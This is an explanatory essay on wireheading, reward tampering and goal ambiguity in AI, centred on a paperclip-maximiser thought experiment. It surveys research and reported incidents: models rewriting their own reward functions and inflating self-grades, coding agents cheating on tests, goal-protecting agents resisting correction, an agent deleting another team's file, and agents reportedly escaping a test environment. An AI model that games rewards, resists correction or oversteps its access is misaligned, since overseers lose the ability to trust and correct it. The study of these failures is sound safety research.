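V(a) = Σ P(inner state | a) × u(inner state)

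The formula sums over all the inner states that might result. The condition of the sensors does not appear in it, so the agent cannot gain by tampering with them. But sensors and counters are physical objects too, so a machine whose goal is a high number on its reward counter has a goal about the state of the world, and it will wirehead. To avoid this, its goal must concern a part of the world other than its own instruments.

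The condition need not hold exactly. Suppose tampering with the sensors could never change the machine's utility by more than the value of five paperclips. The machine might then overvalue one option by five paperclips and undervalue another by five, so it would give up at most ten real paperclips for a better reading.

Yampolskiy also objects that a machine that fully understood its own design might realise that its "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and then choose an easier one. But the paperclip maximiser's utility function contains no such meta-goal. If the maximiser learned that it was a goal-pursuing machine, it would evaluate that fact by how it could help make more paperclips. The objection is stronger against an agent with no settled goal, and Yampolskiy explains some people's drug-taking by their lack of one.

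### When a stranger forges the evidence

These arguments concern a machine's motive to deceive itself, and don't cover a stranger who wants to deceive it. To resist him, the machine needs a correct model of its sensors. Hibbard is not much worried about inaccurate models, because he thinks they would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But a machine could understand steel, magnets and electric motors perfectly and still be wrong about one video feed.

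Suppose that the stranger claims to have a press that gets twice as many paperclips out of the same steel. He asks for enough steel to make 50,000 paperclips and promises to make 100,000. The machine thinks there is a 10% chance that he has such a press. He then sends a video of the press at work. If the press exists, the video would certainly look like this. If it does not, he must have forged the video, and the machine estimates that he would manage this with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the press exists is now

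0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × f)

If the machine sets *f* at 1%, the probability rises to 92%, so it expects about 92,000 paperclips from the deal and sends the steel. With *f* at 50%, the probability is only 18%, and it keeps the steel. It sends the steel only if *f* is below about 11%. If the video is forged, a machine that trusted it loses 50,000 paperclips.

The machine has good reason to avoid this trap, but to do so it has to judge accurately how likely the video is to be forged. It could examine the video for flaws, ask for a sample or send its own camera, and a more intelligent machine would think of better tests. But every test relies on some other sensor, which the stranger may also have tampered with.

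### Learning the goal from the reward

For many goals, designers would struggle to write a utility function about the world. Everitt and Hutter mention making humans happy, which is too vague to write as a formula. Even with a simple goal, the machine may represent the world inside a neural network where nobody can find the part that stands for a paperclip. A reward is much easier, because the designers only have to send a higher number when they are more satisfied.

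Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience without giving the agent an incentive to tamper. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats the reward as evidence about what the designers want and tries to bring that about. It starts with several hypotheses about the designers' utility function and updates their probabilities as rewards arrive.

This is not enough by itself, because an agent can tamper with evidence. Suppose the machine is unsure whether its designers want it to melt its paperclips down. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that they would hate this (utility −1) and a one-third chance that they would love it (utility +1). Leaving the paperclips alone has a utility of 0 either way. The machine then considers melting the paperclips and jamming its reward sensor at +1. Only designers who love melting would send +1 in that situation, so the machine predicts that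 the reading will make it certain they love it. It gives the plan a value of 1 and carries it out. Everitt and Hutter work through the same numbers for a chess program that decides to lose. They prove that without a further constraint their agent is equivalent to an ordinary reward-maximiser.

The constraint compares two predictions. The agent's model of the world gives a probability B(r | s) that its sensor will report the reward *r* in state *s*. Its beliefs about the designers give a probability C(r | s) that they would consider *r* the right reward for that state. The agent may take an action only if

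B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every possible reward and every state that the action might lead to. If the machine jams the sensor, B gives a reward of +1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only one-third. The rule therefore forbids the plan. Melting the paperclips with an honest sensor is allowed, but its value is

⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓

The machine leaves the paperclips alone.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the reward drops out of the agent's calculation. The agent chooses whatever is best according to its current beliefs about what the designers want, but can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should make you more confident that there is some, but deciding to open the fridge should not. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. The designers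 don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, and any list they made would probably contain mistakes.

In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which a false sensor reported the highest reward, 3. The constrained agent worked out the right probabilities for ten candidate utility functions. Under most settings, its constraint left it with only states that had accurate sensors.

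The design can still fail in several ways:

- Everitt and Hutter's proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They leave longer sequences to future work.
- The two predictions must agree whenever the sensor is honest. The designers could calibrate them in a few situations that they know to be free of tampering, and two were enough in the simulation. Nobody knows how well this would work with a very large set of possible goals.
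- The rule can miss tampering that happens to produce the expected reward. If the designers would send 0 anyway, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with no incentive to tamper will rarely do so by accident.
- The rule does not stop other people from tampering. A stranger who controlled the reward sensor could teach the machine that its designers wanted the paperclips melted.
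- One hypothesis about the designers is that they want the sensor to report a high reward. This fits every reward that the machine could ever receive, so no evidence will count against it. Everitt and Hutter hope that it can start with a probability low enough to be harmless.

### Tracing the incentive to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) develops a general method for checking whether a design gives an agent a reason to tamper. The method uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and looks for paths from the agent's decisions to its reward. The agent can have a reason to influence a variable for the sake of its effects only if that variable lies on such a path. Being on a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has such a reason, so the method can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't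 prove that one exists.

An AI can tamper with its reward function, for example by rewriting the counting program, or with the function's inputs, for example by taping a photograph over the camera lens. A design that prevents one may not prevent the other.

To illustrate tampering with the reward function, they use a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the error if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

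| Agent | How it scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Goal-protecting | By its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Change-ignoring | By its present reward function, as if later changes would not affect its behaviour | Neither avoids the user nor switches the rewards, and collects diamonds |
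| Direct learner | By what the user really wants, which it learns from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The goal-protecting agent reasons like the realistic agent that refused to make staples, so it also refuses its designers' correction. The change-ignoring agent accepts the correction because, like the ignorant agent, it is indifferent to changes in its reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

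The direct learner has a reason to seek the correction, but it depends on its designers' assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. It never observes what they want directly, so it cannot check those assumptions against experience. Its incentive to get more information might also lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. A related design pursues the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This agent gains nothing by manipulating the user, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

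Most of these results also assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If a trading partner could inspect the machine's reward function, the machine might gain by changing it to look more cooperative.

To illustrate input tampering, Everitt and colleagues let an agent tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A standard agent covers its whole field of view with them and walks to the goal area. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the full history of actions and observations, as Dewey's utility function does. If some fixed way of acting reliably accomplishes the task, there must be a reward function that rewards only acting that way. But anyone who could write that function could more easily program the agent to act that way directly.

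Their other remedy develops Hibbard's idea by giving the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. These beliefs can remain accurate while the image is false, because the agent can take the pictures off the lens again and has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it would then see. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going and the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores its belief that the bin is probably full as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1). If further training changes its internal code so that the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite outcome. A goal-protecting agent may resist such training, even when it would have made the agent better at spotting forgeries.

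The designers could instead try to isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. Some precautions could make tampering more attractive. For example, if the counting program has its own camera, a reward-maximiser can tape a photograph over that lens and still see what it is doing, whereas covering a shared camera would also block the view it needs for its work.

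## Experiments with agents that can fake success

The agents in these proofs calculate the value of every plan, including plans to forge their own evidence. Most real learning systems are simpler: the system tries an action, a program scores the result, and training makes whatever preceded a high score more likely. Such a system can learn to fake success without ever comparing faked success with real success.

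Experiments on learning systems therefore test whether training rewards counterfeit success, and it often does. None of the experiments described here shows that an agent knowingly chose a counterfeit. To show that, the experimenter would have to know the agent's goal and know that the agent foresaw what the counterfeit would do for it.

### Early cases

One of the first recorded cases involved Eurisko, a program that was not an agent in the ordinary sense. It looked for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as microchip design and a naval war game, and gave each rule a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000 according to how useful the rule had been. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes an early rule, H59, whose Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat's team could not at first see why it scored so well. They then found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own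 name to the list of discoverers.

The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have altered any safeguard written into it. Lenat's team eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify. Yampolskiy thinks hiding the reward function like this will probably work for systems less capable than people. He expects a superintelligent system to get around it, as do Everitt and colleagues.

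He also quotes Lenat on a second failure. On some nights, Eurisko changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries. It then fully met the new standard by doing nothing until morning.

H59 was a piece of code that the scoring system happened to favour. It had no picture of the world and no goals. Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions. They trained models on a series of tasks increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to do that.

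In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) put the rate of this behaviour below 1%, but it persisted after the experimenters retrained the models on honest behaviour and trained them to be harmless. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as weak, partly because ordinary training might never include such a series of tasks.

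### Models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use a model's judgement of its own work in training. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when that judgement sets the reward. They first proved that faking is the best policy if it always pays the maximum reward of 1 and honest work pays at most some smaller amount *r* on average. An agent that works honestly for one round loses at least

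1 − r

and can never make up the loss, because faking already earns the maximum in every later round. If honest summaries earn 0.2, each one costs the agent at least 0.8.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure scored the summaries. The training took three forms:

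- In the *control* condition, the reward was the true score.
- In the *honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the *self-grade* condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. It reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, but it was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

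Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks make the certain reward from a high grade more attractive early in training. Part of the difference may come from how inflation is measured, since a model that always gives itself full marks and is right 80% of the time can't have inflation above 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic while still getting 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn to cheat without losing the ability to do the task.

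The honest and self-grade conditions used the same grading prompt, so a model could not tell from it whether its grade would count. The inflation specific to the self-grade condition must have come from how training adjusted the model after each reward, which could happen without the model understanding that its grade counted. The result fits the theory of reward-maximisers, but it does not show a model reasoning its way to the top grade. Africa and Ting also warn that larger models might resist the temptation to inflate their grades, or might inflate them more subtly.

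### A reset button for needs

The self-grading models did well as measured by the reward they received. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied a reward that made giving up on the task a mistake even for an agent that cared only about reward.

The agent moves around a small grid, where it has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal pays up to 1, and less if the agent is slow. The agent also has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and each step pays the amount by which the drive falls:

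reward at step t = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Over a whole episode, the intermediate values cancel out, so the total reward for relieving needs is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, so this total can't exceed 0.75. Some researchers have proposed capped rewards of this kind because an agent gains little by pursuing them to extremes.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. An agent that uses it at the start of an episode collects the whole 0.75 at once and can still go on to the goal. On 200 sample layouts, an agent that used the reset once or twice and solved the task could always earn at least 1.46, while one that never solved it could earn at most 0.75.

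Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset and in 71 of 80 runs without it, starting from the same random seeds. In a second task, the reset reduced successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents from the first task, they collected 93–96% of the capped reward but less than half of the total they could have earned.

Here, faking success was bad according to the reward that trained the agents, which none of the results on self-grading showed. But the agents had hardly weighed up the options, as their choice of actions stayed close to random. In 77 of the runs with a reset, the agent reached the goal at some point and later failed, but it had at least partly learned the way there before failing in only 7 of those runs. Most of the agents never learned the task, so they can't have given it up in favour of the reset.

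Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which is enough to keep its needs low. This relief is immediate and frequent, while the agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, so it mostly learns when to use the reset.

Charging for the reset solved the problem:

| Price per use | Runs solved, out of 20 | Median uses per episode |
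|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38.6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The change probably came between 0.01 and 0.1 because 27 uses at 0.01 each deduct only about 0.27 from a reward of up to 0.75, which still leaves a net gain. At 0.1 each, they would deduct 2.7. Agents rewarded only for the task solved it in 11 of 20 runs, and those with needs but no reset solved it in all 20. The extra reward therefore helped agents solve the task until they could supply it themselves.

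Metoyer recorded predictions before each of the main rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One was that agents would keep using the reset despite a penalty of 0.1 and solve the task in only about 3 of 20 runs. Several others concerned a different exploit, in which the agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve its need to grasp things. Metoyer expected this in 12 of 20 runs of the second task when needs grew fastest, but no agent was still doing it at the end of training. A formula for the strength of the temptation failed to predict how often agents would give in to it. Metoyer also guessed that agents developed the habit before they had found the goal. But when early training started them in the room with the goal, 10 of 20 still developed the habit, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. The hypothesis that needs that refill would speed up learning also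 failed.

The collapse is therefore much better established than any explanation of it. The evidence also comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with the reset always within reach. After the experiments, Metoyer calculated the best possible returns for an agent that could see the whole grid, but the tested agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares.

### How often current models cheat

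Language models now do long tasks on computers, and developers often train them with automatic scoring. In coding, for example, a model may get a reward when its program passes a set of tests. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test that measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of its runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

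These figures also cover tasks other than coding and misconduct other than faking success. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent did free the space, so it hadn't faked success, but it shouldn't have deleted the file.

Anthropic has tested its models on coding problems that have no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% when discouraged. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models cheat in everyday work, where a model can usually succeed honestly.

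Telling a model not to cheat helps, though not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity exercises. When the models received no warning, 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions cut the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. A table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) shows the cheating rate rising from 80% to 95% after a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

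A model that cheats after a warning seems more like a deliberate cheat than H59, since it was at least given the rule it breaks. Its goal is still unknown, however. Training may have made it want to pass the test, in which case cheating serves its goal, or it may have no such goal and be repeating what worked in training.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) argues that models cheat out of habit. On hard coding problems in a setting where the answer could not leak, nearly every model tested tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" that models pick up from training environments where answers do leak, and denies that it is a sign of intelligence. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which fits a habit triggered by failure but also a calculation that cheating is worthwhile only when honest work is unlikely to succeed.

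Agents can go to considerable effort to fake success. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

All these rates depend on someone noticing the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and so builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test in which AI systems had to find the cheating in 169 records of other agents' work. The records averaged 264 commands each, and typically only one command was a cheat. The best system scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missed cheats and false accusations.

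Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with its model Sol. This category is broader than reward hacking. OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested as one limit on what such results can show.

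## Ambiguity about what counts as a paperclip

The stranger returns with a jar of grey dust and truthfully explains that each grain is a steel wire bent into the shape of a paperclip, 20 nanometres long. He offers to turn all the factory's steel into the same dust. The steel in one ordinary 3-centimetre paperclip would make about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ grains, because each grain is 1.5 million times smaller in all three dimensions. The machine's sensors work, nobody has altered its goal, and it knows exactly what it would get, so it only has to decide whether the grains are paperclips.

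In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether staples or C-clamps count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it would snap as soon as anyone used it or if it exists only in a computer simulation. He also asks whether an ordinary clip still counts when the machine has used up all the paper and people. He concludes that the goal of maximising paperclips is "radically underspecified". Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that would not help much, because the sample also has a history and some dust on its surface, and the designers would have to explain which similarities matter.

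### When the goal settles the question

Suppose the machine's utility function counts any steel object of the right shape as a paperclip, whatever its size. The machine should then accept the offer, because this definition, though easy to satisfy, is already part of its goal.

If the function counts only clips that can hold ten sheets of paper, the dust is worth nothing. Arguing about the meaning of "paperclip" or bribing a dictionary publisher to redefine it would not change that, because the function depends on what the wires can do. The bribe would work on a machine whose goal was to make as many as possible of whatever next year's dictionary calls a paperclip, though that machine might also bribe the publisher itself.

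Some philosophers think that no goal can settle every such question. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) follow Wittgenstein in arguing that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a clever machine can always find a reading that its designers dislike. They compare this with American football, where players once linked arms in a V-shaped wedge and charged down the field. No rule forbade the wedge, but it was dangerous and dull, so the sport's rule-makers banned it to protect values that were not written in the rules.

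This is a serious problem for designers, who cannot list every wedge in advance, but it helps the stranger less than it seems to. A program that measures a wire's length, shape and strength and returns a number will also return one for the dust, whether or not anybody approves, so the machine has nothing left to interpret.

### When the goal leaves the question open

A goal with gaps is an unfinished utility function. The designers may have supplied examples instead of a formula, or a formula that doesn't cover a new case. The machine then has to extend its goal to cover that case, and anyone who influences how it does so also influences what it pursues.

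In a proposal that Bostrom developed from Dewey's work, the agent weighs candidate utility functions by their probability, as in value reinforcement learning, and acts on the average. Suppose that the machine has two candidates. The strict one counts only clips that hold paper, and the loose one counts any wire of the right shape. A coil of steel will make 1,000 ordinary paperclips or 20,000 miniature ones that hold nothing. If *w* is the probability of the loose reading, the two options are worth

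Ordinary: (1 − w) × 1,000 + w × 1,000 = 1,000

Miniature: (1 − w) × 0 + w × 20,000 = 20,000w

The machine switches to miniature clips once *w* passes 5%, so the stranger only has to persuade it that they might be paperclips.

The loose reading has this advantage because it produces bigger numbers, and the designers could remove much of it by rescaling. Suppose they score the best result possible with the coil as 1 on each reading. Ordinary clips are then worth 1 on the strict reading and 0.05 on the loose one, while miniature clips are worth 0 on the strict reading and 1 on the loose one. The stranger would then have to push *w* above 51%. But the concept of a paperclip doesn't determine which scale the designers should use.

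Whether the machine has been cheated depends on what makes a reading of "paperclip" correct. If its goal is to make what its designers meant by the word, and they meant something that holds paper, then accepting a bad argument for the loose reading would leave it with fewer real paperclips. It therefore has a reason to check the argument, perhaps by asking the designers. If nothing makes either reading correct, choosing the loose one isn't a mistake.

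A participant in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggested leaving some cases unresolved, such as a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and puts back together. A machine could likewise make only undisputed paperclips, but it would then behave as if it had adopted the strict reading of "paperclip".

### An agent that chooses its own easy reading

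The machine may come to favour an easily satisfied reading of "paperclip" even without a stranger pushing it to. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes "thinkful wishing", in which an agent comes to want what it can easily get. People do this when they decide that they never wanted something they couldn't have. It is the reverse of wishful thinking, in which people come to believe that the world is as they want it to be.

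*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how an agent that is still learning its goal can have an incentive to do this. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

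| Parent asked | Advice | Reward if banking is the goal | Reward if medicine is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Banker | 9 | 0 |
| Father | Doctor | 10 | 1 |

The child asks its mother and gets a reward of 9, because asking its father would give it only 1. But asking the father is better by the standard of either career, so the child has accepted a guaranteed loss on both goals in order to end up with the easier one.

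Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can change which goal it expects to learn. They trained agents on a small grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1 and an agent could ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent gave the two careers equal weight until it asked, so it avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 for this, which is half of 10, less 0.1 for the move. By the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

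A machine told to make whatever its foreman calls a paperclip would have the same incentive to pick a lenient foreman, or to avoid asking a strict one, and it would count the result as success.

Stopping the agent from changing the odds of each goal isn't enough to prevent it from manipulating its goals. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want its opponent to win instead. The chance that it will want white to win is one-half either way, but it makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

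The stronger condition is that the goal must be *uninfluenceable*, meaning it depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. An agent told to follow what somebody wrote there an hour ago can only find out what it says. An agent told to follow what the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward function. It can't do this if told to follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

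The drawback is that designers must decide a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. They must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which can be as vague as "paperclip".

### When the machine's picture of the world changes

A goal that was clear when the designers wrote it can become unclear as the machine learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies an agent whose utility function refers to states or objects in its model of the world (its "ontology"). If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the function may no longer refer to anything. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may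 not contain atoms.

*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, gives the example of a machine that maximises diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Suppose the machine can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, its best explanation is that a vast computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating them. The machine then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside the simulation, and no longer tries to make what we would call diamonds.

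De Blanc proposes translating the old utilities into the new model. For each new state *x*, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state *s*. The utility of the new state is the average

U_new(x) = Σₛ φ(s | x) × U_old(s)

A program searches for φ together with a map in the other direction, adjusting both until each model can be used to simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

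De Blanc's test case is a robot that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle ones. The last column below applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old squares are worth 0, 10, 20 and 30 paperclips.

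| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility in paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 |

Both translations look sensible. But the method works only when both models have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and large models need too much computation. Even for the corridor, the search sometimes settled on inferior maps, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will improve on it.

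It also matches states by how they behave and what the agent would observe, which may not be what matters about them. Once the diamond machine knows about neutrons, it discovers carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier. A map based on behaviour would probably count it as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares asking whether carbon-14 counts as carbon with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which nobody can settle just by describing the chimpanzee's brain more accurately. The machine could ask its programmers, but if it defined programmers as things made of atoms, it would first have to work out what a programmer is.

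The stranger can therefore exploit the new model too. If he influences how the machine classifies bent wires, he influences which of them it values as it valued the old paperclips. Yampolskiy warns that a clever agent might even change its own ontology on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism. Petersen sees a subtler danger. No agent can track every particle, so each must decide which details to ignore, and it can be hard to tell a simplification that helps the agent reach its goal from one that makes the goal look closer than it is.

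Sometimes a machine's goal refers to something that does not exist. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines a machine built to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven, which then discovers that there are no souls. He argues that only goals stated entirely in physical quantities are sure to stay well defined as a machine learns more. A paperclip of a specified alloy, size and shape comes much closer to meeting that requirement than a soul does.

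### From vague goals to ethics

Petersen thinks that vagueness might make a superintelligence safer. His argument has five steps:

1. Designers cannot specify a complex goal completely, so the machine has to learn the rest of it.
2. It cannot test its final goal against a further goal, because the further goal would then be the real final one. It can only look for coherence, meaning a set of beliefs, plans and readings of its goal that fit together with as little conflict as possible.
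3. A coherent agent's plans must fit with those of its later selves. Software can be copied and rewritten, so no sharp line separates a later self from a descendant. A shared goal connects them in what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread".
4. The thread also runs backwards. The designers aimed the machine at their own goals, so it should interpret its goal in the light of theirs. It would work out why people want paperclips and make useful ones.
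5. No sharp line separates the designers' goals from other people's either. The machine would end up looking for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning consists of.

A machine that reasoned like this would turn down the dust, since nobody wanted it. It would also leave people alive to use the paperclips. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He excludes machines with goals simple enough to write down in full, and admits that making precisely specified paperclips might be one of those goals.

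The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is weaker than the third. The machine cares what its successors want only because they will affect how many paperclips there are. Pleasing its designers produces no paperclips unless they can still help or hinder it. The designers' intentions are excellent evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but the machine needs that evidence only if it is trying to find out what they meant. It could resolve the ambiguity in its goal just as coherently by adopting the loose reading and making dust.

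The absence of sharp lines also doesn't show that the machine shares other people's goals. A series of small steps can connect very different things. The machine may be unable to say exactly when a modified copy stops being itself, and still see that its programmer had different goals, such as a salary and a quiet weekend.

Some philosophers hold that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. Petersen answers them with Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen hopes to avoid this objection by adding the machine's beliefs about personal identity to coherence. But Caligula could agree that the boundaries between people are blurred and still want all of them to suffer.

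Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishes understanding morality from being moved by it. A superintelligence might give the best available answers about what it ought to do and write excellent ethics papers, while wanting only paperclips. Dung's example doesn't directly refute Petersen, because Dung's machine has a settled goal and Petersen's is still working out its goal. But Petersen does need to show that the machine would adopt other people's goals as its own and not merely learn what they are.

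Petersen later described his argument as the best comfort he could offer, and "pretty cold". He now says that no agent can seek coherence for its own sake, because it needs some goals to make coherent. He proposes instead that designers give the machine many simple goals, such as rewards for smiles, laughter and people's reports that they are happy, in the hope that it will infer a single friendly goal behind them. The result would depend on the mixture, and he expects that designers could not refine it by trial and error, because they would probably have no chance to correct a superintelligence after the first error.

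## Trades that lead to a sure loss

A trader can use a money pump to cheat some agents just by knowing what they prefer and making his offers in the right order. He doesn't have to lie to them, change their goals or argue about the meaning of a word.

Suppose an AI similar to the paperclip maximiser, but less careful, has to compare three presses. It scores each press from 1 to 3 on speed, efficient use of steel and durability. It prefers whichever of any two presses scores higher on more of these criteria.

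| Press | Speed | Thrift | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Press A beats press B on speed and thrift, B beats press C on speed and durability, and C beats A on thrift and durability. The machine therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It owns press A and 100 paperclips, and it will give up one paperclip whenever it can swap its press for one it prefers.

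| Swap | Press it now holds | Paperclips left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
| A for C | C | 99 |
| C for B | B | 98 |
| B for A | A | 97 |

After three swaps the machine has the press it began with and three fewer paperclips. The trader can then start again, and after 33 rounds the machine has one paperclip left.

The paperclip maximiser would never make such trades. It ranks presses by how many paperclips it expects from each, so if it expects more from A than from B, and more from B than from C, it can't expect more from C than from A. Omohundro and Yudkowsky have argued that capable AIs in general would learn to avoid sure losses, and would therefore come to make decisions the way the maximiser does, whatever their goals. If they are right, the maximiser is a fair model of how advanced AI will make decisions.

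### When the agent sees the trades coming

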